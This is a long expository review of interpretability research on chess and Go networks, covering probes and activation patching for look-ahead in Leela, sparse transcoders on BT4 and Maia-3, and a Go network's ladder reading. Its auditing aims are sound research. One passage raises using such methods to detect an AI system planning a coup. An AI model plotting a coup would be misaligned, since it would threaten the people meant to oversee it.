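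The probe's direction also doesn't seem to control the choice. Subtracting it from the activations often damages Leela's play, but Jenner said that random changes to the activations can do as much harm. The team has no experiment in which adding a direction from a probe makes the network prepare for a different future move. That would be better evidence than damage, which can have many causes, because a switch from one sensible plan to another is very unlikely to happen by accident.

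### Five and seven moves into a line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how the same network handles moves further into the future. Cruz counts from the move the network is about to play, so the fifth move is the player's third and the seventh is the player's fourth. For moves three and five, Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, but gives the weak network's cut-offs as 5% and 70%, while the appendix by Jenner and colleagues gives 10% and 50%. Cruz also used another 2,200 puzzles, chosen by looser rules, with lines of exactly seven moves.

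Cruz sorts puzzles by where the moves land. The first square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, is type 112. Type 123 uses three different squares, and in type 122 the player captures the piece the opponent just moved.

Patching the third move's target has the largest effect in type 112, a smaller one in type 123 and the smallest in type 122. The fifth move's target shows the same order when the last three moves follow these patterns. In type 11223, the player sacrifices a piece on each of two squares and then moves to a third, and patching the fifth move's target has a large effect. The effect is very small in type 11233, where the fifth move is a capture on the square the opponent has just moved to. Perhaps the network doesn't need to work out such captures in advance because they are usually easy to find later.

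The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching has a small effect in most types, the order between types holds only partly, and a probe for the move's target does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The paper's summary that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead is true only in this weak sense.

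L12H12 also seems to handle more distant moves. In some five-move types it carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first's, and in a few seven-move types it does so weakly from the seventh's. It responds more to the pattern of squares than to how far off the move is. If the network had learned a separate method for each tactic, we would have little reason to expect one head to treat moves 3, 4 and 5 as it treats moves 1, 2 and 3. This is some of the best evidence for a general mechanism. But at least two types, 12334 and 12344, don't fit the rule, and Cruz derived it from the same results that support it, so new puzzles would provide a fairer test.

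Other results are less consistent. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in mate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. In types 122 and 123, patching any single head has little effect. The opponent's moves have no significant direct effect under patching, so an inspector who relied on patching would conclude that the network ignores them. Yet probes can read the target squares of those moves with high accuracy, which would lead an inspector who relied on probes to conclude that the network represents them well.

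### Looking along one line and comparing several

This evidence does not show that Leela's network searches, meaning that it compares different lines of play. In their LessWrong post, Jenner and colleagues describe how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a generally safe move. They strongly suspect that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but their published experiments follow only one.

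Cruz tested whether the network compares two lines of play, using puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After each first move, the network had to give at least 70% to one reply and then to one follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles whose best line ended in mate, having found that mate triggers different behaviour. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

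When Cruz patched the target square of the first move in one line (B), the first move of the other line (A) became more likely, as expected. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect. So a square that matters only later in one line can influence whether the network chooses the other line now.

The way the network computes its probabilities could produce this result without search. The probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B each have 50% and patching lowers B's raw score by 1. A's probability rises to *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 73%, although its own raw score hasn't changed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network looks ahead along two lines, each of which affects the score of its own first move. Cruz's study of L12H12 also supports this claim, since the head seems to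 handle the two lines independently. Whether this counts as search depends on whether picking the higher of two scores counts as comparing lines. MCTS does much more than this when it drops a failing line and explores a better one.

The sample is also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four types that Cruz plots. Cruz estimates that half to two thirds of the puzzles have a noticeable gap between the two first moves, which may explain some of the weaker effects.

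Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that avoids the problem with probabilities. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence, and measured the value head's evaluation instead of the move probabilities. Disturbing one of the moves left the evaluation high. Disturbing both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, which is consistent with the network representing that either move would be enough to win. Because an evaluation doesn't have to be divided among moves, this would be better evidence that the network combines lines. The team didn't find a way to generate many such positions automatically and never turned the test into a proper experiment.

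Cruz ran into the same shortage. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles had two first moves of type 112 that both force mate in two, so Cruz composed such positions by hand, and the network sometimes missed both mates. Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training. Their absence from the Lichess puzzles is poor evidence for that, because Lichess selects puzzles with only one winning move.

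| Result | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe names the third move's target | The network represents a future move | Doesn't show that the network uses it |
| Patching the third move's target | The choice depends on information held there | The information could be part of a learned pattern |
| Zeroing one weight in L12H12 | That information reaches the first move's target | Large effect in only a minority of puzzles |
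| Blocking piece-movement heads | The network uses consequences of the third move | The same heads have simpler jobs |
| Patching fifth and seventh moves (Cruz) | Look-ahead extends further along one line | Depends on puzzle type and fades by the seventh |
| Patching two alternative lines (Cruz) | Look-ahead along more than one line | Could follow from probabilities adding up to 1 |
| Disturbing two mates | The evaluation combines lines, a step towards search | A few positions, unpublished |

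### The objection that Leela has only learned patterns

The second row of the table led to a long dispute. A LessWrong user argued in a comment on the post by Jenner and colleagues that the experiments could not, even in principle, distinguish look-ahead from recognizing patterns spanning several moves.

The argument uses the knight puzzle. In training, a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers its escape square g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would also suggest the move in positions where it fails. More training would teach it the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The resulting pattern would depend on h4, because the rook has to land there. Patching h4 would then ruin the network's choice of move, as it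 does in the experiments, even though the network had not looked ahead to the rook move.

This critic distinguishes looking ahead from learned patterns by how well the ability generalises. A network that looks ahead can apply what it has learned about blocking a check to a new combination, while one that relies on patterns must have seen the blocking bishop, or something very like it, in training. The critic added that a human would play the knight move instantly in a fast game, without calculating.

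Jenner replied that there is a spectrum between the two. A network might learn the pattern only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It might learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave its file, and so doesn't really protect g6 against any white piece. Each step makes the pattern more like a general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same job in a broad range of positions.

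In September 2024 the critic followed up with their own experiment on the same network, which checked the value head's estimate of the chance of winning. If the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, that estimate should also be high. If it has only recognised a promising type of move, the estimate could stay low.

The critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. They removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is already winning and the task is to find the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White mates in fewer than ten moves.

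The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, which the critic found impressive, but its evaluations were less impressive. It put White's chance of winning at around 40% when it chose correctly, however long the mate was, and at about 30% when it chose wrongly. It also tended to solve longer mates more often than shorter ones. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems the network had solved, although White had a forced win in every one. The critic saw no sign of the jump in confidence that a person has on spotting a mate. They accepted that look-ahead might contribute occasionally, but thought the results ruled it out as a substantial source of Leela's strength.

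Jenner answered that these problems were probably too hard. Leela may have picked many of the first moves because they looked natural, without calculating why they win. The original study had used the weak network to remove such cases. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the patching effects would be smaller, the weak network would often give the right move a fair probability, and Leela would be less confident and get more of the later moves wrong. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to complain that it selected problems that such networks are bad at.

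The evidence about longer mates is the weakest part of the critic's case. A mate in eight by White takes 15 single moves, and nobody claims that the network looks that far. Mates in two take three moves, which is within the range where look-ahead seems to work, so the network should find these easiest. It doesn't, which supports the critic's case. But composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to show something beautiful, so they probably choose more surprising first moves, as the critic acknowledged. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of surprise. A missed mate in two also doesn't prove that look-ahead was absent, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the network can find a solution in its middle layers and drop it later.

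The low evaluations are harder to dismiss. The policy and value heads read the same layers, and the conference version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues reports that their results also hold for the value network. An estimate of 40% would be strange if the network had represented a forced mate. So on the composed problems, most of its correct moves probably came from something other than representing the mate, and Jenner more or less concedes this in a reply. The same conclusion doesn't follow for the 22,500 filtered puzzles, where Leela also had to be confident about every later move of its own. The value test could also have been run on the filtered puzzles, and Jenner offered to run the patching tests on the composed problems if the critic shared the data.

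By the end they disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Cruz likewise leaves open whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments are good evidence that, in sharp positions with a sacrifice, the network's choice depends on information about specific future moves, and that it processes this information with the same parts in many positions. They don't show how the network gets this information, which was the critic's question.

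Only a test of generalisation could settle that. The critic proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, while leaving one tactical theme out of the mate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead could still recognise mates with that theme by following its own good moves to the end. Jenner expected the outcome to depend on how broad the theme was and how much computation the two tasks shared.

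The distinction matters to an auditor because the two kinds of network fail in different positions. A network that relies on patterns should go wrong when an unusual detail, such as the bishop on d2, breaks a familiar combination. One that looks ahead should cope with that detail but go wrong when the refutation lies further down the line than it can look ahead.

### When nobody knows the best line

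In every published experiment on the puzzles, the researchers knew the answer beforehand. They patched h4 because the rook lands there in the solution. They also used the solution to choose which weight in L12H12 to zero, and they trained the probe on thousands of solutions. Even Cruz's sorting of puzzles into types requires the full line of moves.

Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles that Leela solves. The conference version of their paper explains that when the network is right, there is one correct line to look for. When it is wrong, it may be looking ahead along a bad line, but there are many bad lines and no way to tell which one to test. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later repeated the three tests on 8,648 puzzles where the network's final choice is wrong. It still found signs of look-ahead, with a probe accuracy of up to 79%, but it was looking for the correct line,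 which again came with each puzzle.

This selection limits how far the results generalize. The fall of 1.88 is an average over the 2.5% of puzzles where look-ahead seemed most likely, and puzzles are already unusual positions. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Jenner wrote that the same mechanisms appear to be much less common in random positions, while a lot of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in normal ones. Speaking to Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always going on but that simpler rules often determine the move first. The experiments can't confirm this, because a small effect might mean that the network didn't look ahead, that it did but its move didn't depend on it, or that the researchers tested the wrong square.

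An auditor of a stronger system would usually have a move to explain but no known solution, and the filter excludes such cases. For Leela's bare network, a stronger engine can supply the solution, as Lichess in effect did. An auditor can't do this when the system under audit is the strongest available.

Some of the method would still work, because the procedure for choosing a spoiled position uses only the outputs of Leela and the weak network and doesn't depend on whether the original move is good. An auditor could take the network's preferred move, spoil it, and patch each of the 64 squares at a middle layer to see which ones matter. In the knight puzzle, h4 would stand out. Someone who had no idea why White should give up a knight could ask which white piece can reach h4, find the rook and see the mate. Checking a line is much easier than finding it, so the network's activations could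 help people understand moves beyond their own skill.

Researchers could test this procedure on the existing puzzles by hiding the solutions, using the patching effects alone to predict the third move, and counting how often the prediction is right. The published averages suggest that it would often be right, but they don't give the rate. Researchers could then apply the procedure to moves that Leela gets wrong and see whether it reveals the line that led to the mistake. An auditor could also get a candidate line by playing out the network's own preferred moves, then patch the squares along it. That line might differ from the one the network represented at the start, since the network may detect things in a later position that it missed in the first.

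A probe trained on solved puzzles is riskier to use in this way. Its probabilities add up to 1 over the 64 squares, so some square always comes out as the most likely, even when the network isn't looking ahead. The auditor would have to patch that square and check that the network's choice depends on it.

These methods work best when the point of a move appears soon and is easy to verify, as with a mate. The quiet bishop move that one grandmaster missed in AlphaZero's play depends on a queen sacrifice that comes after the seventh move, and even then White has only a better position. Patching a few squares is unlikely to uncover such a plan, and a person who saw the whole line might still not know whether to trust it.

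Another commenter under the LessWrong post hoped that similar methods could one day reveal whether an AI system was planning a coup, by showing which future actions justify its present ones. Jenner listed several obstacles. Chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly and has clearly defined states and actions, but in a realistic case there might be no examples where anyone knows for sure why the system acted. Jenner added that an observer couldn't even tell from the results whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing another aim that usually coincides with winning.

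The study also discarded material that would be useful to an auditor. Of the few hundred altered versions of each puzzle, the team kept only those in which Leela's probability for the original move fell sharply, because patching requires a change that affects the network's output. The discarded versions may include positions where the change ruins the combination but Leela still recommends it. In a mating puzzle, a short calculation can find these without an engine stronger than Leela. They would be failures of the network, and they would show whether the defenders it overlooks are the unfamiliar ones, as the critic's account predicts.

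## Breaking a chess network's computation into features

Patching shows which squares a network's choice depends on, but not what the hundreds of activations on such a square represent. Labels for single activations are unreliable, as McGrath and colleagues found with AlphaZero. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents each idea as its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap, so it can store more ideas than it has activations. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, nobody can then identify the ideas by looking at one activation at a time.

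### How sparse features work

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts a vector of activations **x** into a much longer list of numbers **h**, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained one on Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a person of a given rating would play. The rebuilt vector is

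**x̂** = **W** **h** + **b**

and training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in **h**)

Each column of **W** is a direction, and each entry of **h**, together with its direction, is a sparse feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second adds λ for every active feature, which stops the autoencoder from copying the activations one by one.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together reproduce the vector (3, 4.2) exactly, with a loss of 2λ. The third feature alone, with a value of 5.16, gives (3.096, 4.128). Its squared error is 0.0144, so its total loss is 0.0144 + λ, which is lower than 2λ whenever λ exceeds 0.0144. The one-feature description is simpler, but it drops a small part of the vector, which might be noise or something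 the network uses.

To name a feature, researchers run many positions through the network, collect those where the feature's value is highest and look for what they have in common. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder finds directions before anyone names them, so it could in principle reveal a machine-only concept.

Human concepts can still influence which features are found. Jiao and colleagues tried autoencoders of several sizes and sparsity levels and kept the one whose features best matched 93 labelled chess concepts. This suited their goal of studying known concepts, but it favours autoencoders that make the network look familiar.

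A transcoder describes a step of the network's computation, whereas an autoencoder describes the activations at one point. In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes each square's vector separately. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input using only a few features.

### Sparse replacements for every layer of BT4

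*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, dated April 2026, applies this method to all of BT4, the 15-layer Leela network. The team trained a transcoder for each layer's MLP and a sparse attention module, called a Lorsa, for each layer's attention. A Lorsa feature reads one number from each square and writes a weighted sum of those numbers along a fixed direction, so if a feature is active on h7, the researchers can see which squares contributed to it.

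Each of these 30 modules has 16,384 features and uses 30 of them on each square. Together, the modules have 491,520 features, of which 57,600 are active in a single position. The team trained the modules on 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million positions, from human games on Lichess.

In every module, the average size of the error is below 30% of the average size of the output, and the explained variance is above 0.6. The first figure looks better than the second because part of a module's output may hardly change between positions, which makes that part easy to reproduce. Explained variance counts only what changes, and the approximation may miss almost 40% of that variation in the weakest modules. Explained variance is more relevant to an audit because a constant part of the output can't explain why the network chooses different moves in different positions.

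The paper doesn't report how well BT4 plays with the replacements in place. Errors in early layers would feed into later ones, so the modules' separate scores don't measure how well the whole network would play. The team tested the original network on mating puzzles, where it solved 99.6% of mates in one and 70.7% of mates in five. Running the same puzzles with all 30 replacements would show how much strength the network loses.

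The interventions don't depend on that missing figure, because the team ran them on the original network. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the network's activations and let the later layers run as usual. This left in place anything the features don't describe.

### Tracing a missed checkmate

The main case study is a position where BT4 ranks another move above a mate in one. White can mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, which is protected there by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

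The team removed the active features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the probability of a move. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects, about 0.35% of those active when a feature is counted separately on each square. They then linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than a tenth. This procedure starts from the network's move and can be run without knowing whether the move is good.

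The first test cut the connection that carries information about the bishop from d3 to h7 in three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8. This lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Without the bishop's protection, the capture would lose the queen, so a network without this information should give the move a probability near zero. Most of the information must therefore reach the decision by other routes.

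Subtracting twice each feature's contribution cut the probability to 0.7%. The team takes this as a sign that features in several layers contribute to the same computation, and the three directions are indeed very similar. But subtracting double the contribution does more than remove it, and may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

A second test gives better evidence. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks it from defending h7. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its value to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%, and four later features related to the attack on h7 disappeared. The change falsely marked the h7 pawn as defended by the rook, and it had the effect a chess player would expect. This effect is more specific than general damage to the network, though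 the team doesn't report copying an unrelated feature to h7 for comparison.

In the third test, the team tried to explain the mistake. Removing White's pawn from g2 raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that marks the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The close match shows that the feature represents the pawn. The team concludes that BT4 overvalues its defensive position, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win.

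That conclusion needs more support. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields the king from a rook that could recapture on g7. Without it, the pawn capture may be a bad move, and BT4 would be correct to score it low. The raw scores fit this reading. Removing the feature raised the mate's score from 2.04 to 3.53, but lowered the pawn capture's from 2.26 to −0.79 and the queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24. Even if the mate's score had stayed the same, the drop in the other two scores would have raised its probability to about 72%.

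The team also tested two later steps in its explanation. Pushing down a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.62 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about three points. These effects are small beside the 62-point change that the explanation is meant to cover. Changing one feature nearly eliminates the mistake, so the study found a cause, but it remains unclear why that feature has such an effect.

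The same method recovered part of the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. In the puzzle where a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook mate on h4, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried that information to g6. The researchers knew the solution when they interpreted the features, but the ranking procedure didn't use it.

In a harder example, a knight move to e5 is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives it 42.7%. The team says that even a strong player, such as its annotator rated above 2100, might miss it and develop a bishop instead. The influential features seem to concern opening a file for a rook, preparing a queen check on f7 and helping the bishop to develop, which are all familiar ideas. The example suggests that people can follow some of the reasons for a move they might not find, but the paper doesn't test whether those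 features are enough to produce the move.

Across many positions, the 100 features that most influence BT4's first-choice move overlap by only 7% with those for its second choice. The team describes this as parallel reasoning about the two moves, but some of the separation comes from the network's design, because it scores a move from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

### How well the names fit

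The team checked the names of 21 features against rules that a computer can apply. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its name. Recall is the share of squares fitting the name that activate the feature.

| Feature's name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
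| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The names fit simple features much better than tactical ones. The feature for the enemy queen's mate threats is active on only a tenth of the squares where such a threat exists, and a third of its activations don't fit the name. The team suggests that several features may each cover a type of mate threat for which the researchers have no separate rule. An auditor who used this feature to detect mate threats would miss most of them.

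A few striking examples can hide this problem. The case study illustrates each feature with the two positions that activate it most strongly. A name can fit both positions but fail on the weaker activations that make up most of the feature's use. The rules also test weaker activations, but not those below 10% of the feature's maximum.

Three chess players also rated how consistent the features seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the MLP's own units. Sparse features are evidently easier to interpret than raw activations. The ratings don't measure what share of the features anyone could name, and the paper doesn't report it. The paper also reports that language models could not interpret the features reliably, so it is hard to see how anyone would name nearly half a million of them.

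### Features that make sense only on their squares

Monroe and colleagues provide a sample for estimating that share. They trained a transcoder on Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves in their test. The transcoder covers the MLPs of only two of the model's eight layers, the fourth and fifth. They say they chose this scope because computing power was limited and early results suggested that these layers were the easiest to interpret.

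The researchers use a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in the fourth layer helps reproduce the outputs of the fourth and fifth layers, while a feature in the fifth helps reproduce only the fifth layer's output. A single feature can therefore represent an idea that persists from one layer to the next.

The sparsity penalty for a feature is proportional to tanh(*c* π *a*), where *a* is the feature's value, π is the average length of its output directions and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows once a feature is strongly active. Without π, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *a* and lengthening the output directions to compensate.

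Some features seemed obscure when the researchers looked only at the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the team saw which square was active. The paper doesn't identify these features, but its labels suggest why seeing the square helps. One feature marks an empty square next to a rook in the corner. Such squares occur in so many positions that the positions alone would seem to have nothing in common. Another marks squares to which a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop. Someone looking at the whole board might notice the bishop but miss the empty square.

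Maia-3, like Leela's transformers, keeps a separate vector for each square, which makes it possible to find features that describe individual squares. Maia-2 doesn't, and Jiao and colleagues averaged its vectors before training their autoencoder, so their features describe whole positions.

Monroe and colleagues labelled the first 20 features in each layer. Feature order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample, unlike the hand-picked list for BT4. Of the 38 features with printed labels, six are labelled as not interpretable and one as not fully interpretable. The other 31 make up 82%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 91%. Two of the 31 have labels that combine ideas that don't obviously belong together, such as a corner rook or a possible move by a central pawn. If those two aren't counted as interpretable, the share is 76%.

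The researchers didn't test their suggested names with rules or interventions, so these percentages show only how often they could suggest one. The table compares the two studies.

| | BT4 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts replaced | MLPs and attention in all 15 layers | MLPs in 2 of 8 layers |
| Features active on a square | 30 of 16,384 per module | About 10%, if the reported sparsity of 0.90 is the share at zero |
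| Reconstruction | Explained variance above 0.6 | Mean squared error of 1.6% |
| Playing strength or accuracy lost | No figure | No figure |
| Share of features named | No figure | 31 of a sample of 38 |
| Names tested by rules | 21 features | None |
| Features tested by intervention | Yes, in case studies | None |

Maia-3's transcoder has a much smaller error, but it seems to use a far larger share of its features at once. If 10% of its 8,192 features are active, about 800 describe a single square, which is too many for a person to follow. Using fewer would make the description easier to read but increase the error. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of active features.

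Jiao and colleagues write that Maia-2's moves and win estimates change little when its activations are passed through their autoencoders. The other two studies lack this kind of check, although here each autoencoder replaces only the MLP part of one layer.

### Human-like and superhuman networks

Maia-3 learned to predict human moves, so its features might be easier for people to name than those of a network that learned from engine play. Chess players choose moves with ideas such as forks and pins in mind, so representing those ideas should help a network predict the moves.

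The two kinds of network behave differently. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia, found that no tested version of Leela or Stockfish matched more than 46% of human moves at any skill level, while Maia's best result was above 52%. The gap is modest, and networks can choose the same move using different features, or different moves using similar features.

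The 2026 studies can't settle whether human-like networks are easier to interpret. Monroe and colleagues chose layers that seemed easy to interpret, while the BT4 team covered every layer. The two teams also used different sparsity levels and checked feature names in different ways. For a fair test, researchers would train the same type of transcoder on Maia-3 and on a Leela network with the same architecture, at matching depths and equal sparsity. Annotators would then label a random sample of features without knowing which network each came from. If they could name 80% of Maia-3's features but only 50% of Leela's, learning from human play would be a likely reason.

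Even a human-like network can encode more about a position than its moves reveal. Jiao and colleagues studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, mostly threats to pieces on particular squares. The probes' accuracy stayed near 96% at every setting, so the weak play didn't come from a failure to encode the threats.

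They then picked the sparse features that best indicated a given concept and amplified them. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features gave only 16.3%, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain. The team had tuned the strength and number of features for each concept and rating, and used only positions that the network could solve at its highest setting. The experiment therefore shows that known features can influence known decisions, but not that an inspector could improve play beyond what the network can already do.

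### How the skill setting changes the layers that matter

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), Litman examined attention heads instead of sparse features. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. The network's parameters stayed the same, so any difference between settings came from the rating it received as input.

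For each move, Litman recorded how much removing a head changed the raw score and used those changes to calculate an average depth:

centre of mass = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)

If heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 1 and heads in layer 5 a total effect of 3, the centre would be the average layer weighted by effect, (2 × 1 + 5 × 3)/4 = 4.25. Litman calculated the centre for knight forks of the king and queen. In 368 positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every setting, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper between settings 700 and 2500. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four types of fork.

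Greater confidence in the right move doesn't explain the shift. In the knight positions, blunders also moved about 0.32 layers deeper, although their probability fell by more than half. The best alternatives to the fork moved 0.29 layers deeper while becoming less likely. So the whole computation seems to shift slightly deeper, and knight forks shift further.

Longer solutions didn't produce larger shifts. Mates in one, two and three shifted by similar amounts relative to the best other move in the same position, while sacrifices showed no clear difference from that move. These results make it unlikely that the network simply looks further ahead in deeper layers.

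One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect at all ratings. Two heads, in layers 5 and 7, became four to eight times more important for knight forks as ratings rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The layer 5 head appears to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman found the layer 7 head harder to explain. These descriptions are hypotheses, because they come from one example position.

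An inspector who mapped the network at a rating of 700 would underestimate two of the heads that matter most at 2500. The transcoder of Monroe and colleagues might also miss related features, because it covers layers 3 and 4, while the heads that grow in importance are in layers 5 and 7 (both papers count from 0). The comparison is loose, because the networks may differ in size and the transcoder replaces MLPs, not attention heads. Still, the layers that are easiest to interpret may not be the ones that distinguish strong play from weak play.

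Litman's result covers ratings only up to 2500 and concerns a network trained on human games. If the trend continued in stronger networks, more of the relevant computation would lie in late, specialised parts, but the study provides no evidence that it continues.

### What the unexplained part could contain

A transcoder is trained to minimise average error, so training does little to make it represent rare ideas. Suppose an idea determines the MLP's entire output on one square in 10,000 and is absent elsewhere. Leaving it out would add about 0.01% to the average squared error. Maia-3's transcoder has an error of 1.6%, which could come from leaving out 160 such ideas. The error may instead consist mostly of small inaccuracies spread over all positions, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

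The choice of training games adds to the problem, because BT4 learned from self-play but its replacements learned from human games. An idea that is common in Leela's games but rare in human ones would have little influence on the features, and testing on positions from human games would also make its omission look harmless. The same type of bias led Schut and colleagues to search AlphaZero's own games for concepts.

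An auditor could look for errors in the sparse replacements that change a network's move without knowing what those errors represent. The auditor would run the network with its replacements on human and self-play positions and collect those where its preferred move changes, since there the missing part of the computation affects the choice. Restoring the error one layer and one square at a time would show where that part is. The auditor could then use a strong engine to check which of the two moves is better and ask a grandmaster to look for a common reason. If the original network's move was usually better and the grandmaster found nothing familiar, those positions would be a good place to search for a machine-only concept.

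## How a Go network reads ladders, and a weakness found by other means

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) traces how a Go network performs one skill that people can check exactly, reading ladders, which is among the first tactics a beginner learns. This approach is narrower than that of sparse features, which aim to describe everything a network computes.

### What a ladder is

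In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) calls the empty points next to a stone its liberties and a group of directly connected stones a chain. The stones in a chain share their liberties, and a chain with none left comes off the board.

In a ladder, Black threatens to capture a white chain that has one liberty left. White extends the chain onto that liberty, which gives it two new ones, and Black fills one of them. This repeats diagonally across the board, and neither side has another sensible move. If the chase reaches the edge, White runs out of room and loses the whole chain. If it first meets another white stone, called a ladder breaker, White escapes and Black is left with a trail of weak stones.

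The chase can last dozens of moves, so one stone on the far side of the board can decide whether Black should start it. A person can read a simple ladder exactly by following the diagonal to see what it hits first, but this is harder for programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that some programs misjudge ladders even after thousands of search steps, and that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gets its ladder readings from a separate hand-written module.

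### Reading Leela Zero's outputs backwards

That module would have made KataGo a poor subject, so Du studied Leela Zero, a public rebuild of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and a separate program from Leela Chess Zero. Du examined only its convolutional network, not its search. The network has 47 million parameters and 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid of activations. The input gives the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, but nothing about ladders or liberties.

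Each layer adds what it computes to its input, then sets negative numbers to zero. Information about a point on the board therefore tends to stay at that point, and most channels keep their role for many layers. Some hold the positions of one player's stones from the first layer to the last, while others change role partway. In two positions Du examined with the logit lens, the moves that scored highest in the final output already stood out at layer 10, although the output as a whole did not closely resemble the final one until after layer 30.

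This persistence let Du work backwards from the output weights. The policy head combines the 256 channels into two boards that each already look like a map of good moves, then does little more than copy them to the output. One board sits a row lower than the other, and its spare top row holds information about passing, a legal move that has no point on the Go board. The other board also slightly affects the score for passing, mostly through its third row from the bottom.

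Du saw that this should cause an error. Rotating a Go position has no effect on how to play it, but the network should be more likely to pass when the good moves lie in that row. Du built such a position in four equivalent orientations, and in the predicted one the network gave passing two to three times the probability it had in the others. The position is artificial and the error minor, but Du predicted it from the weights alone, and a Go player would have had no reason to look for it.

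The value head combines the channels into a single board, where evidence for a win and evidence for a loss form two checkerboards, offset by one column. Nothing in Go corresponds to this pattern, and Du does not explain its cause.

### One channel that records the breaker

For the ladder experiments, Du made 50 pairs of positions. The positions in each pair were identical except that one had a breaker. Black was to move, and Du measured the log probability the network gave to the move that continues the chase. Du then patched activations from each position with a breaker into its partner without one. An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network responded as if the breaker were there.

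Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for channel 244, the next most important. The table gives these effects as average log probabilities and the corresponding probabilities.

| What the network received | Log probability of continuing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No breaker | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| No breaker, channel 244 patched | −1.31 | 27% |
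| No breaker, channel 118 patched | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| Breaker | −3.375 | 3.4% |

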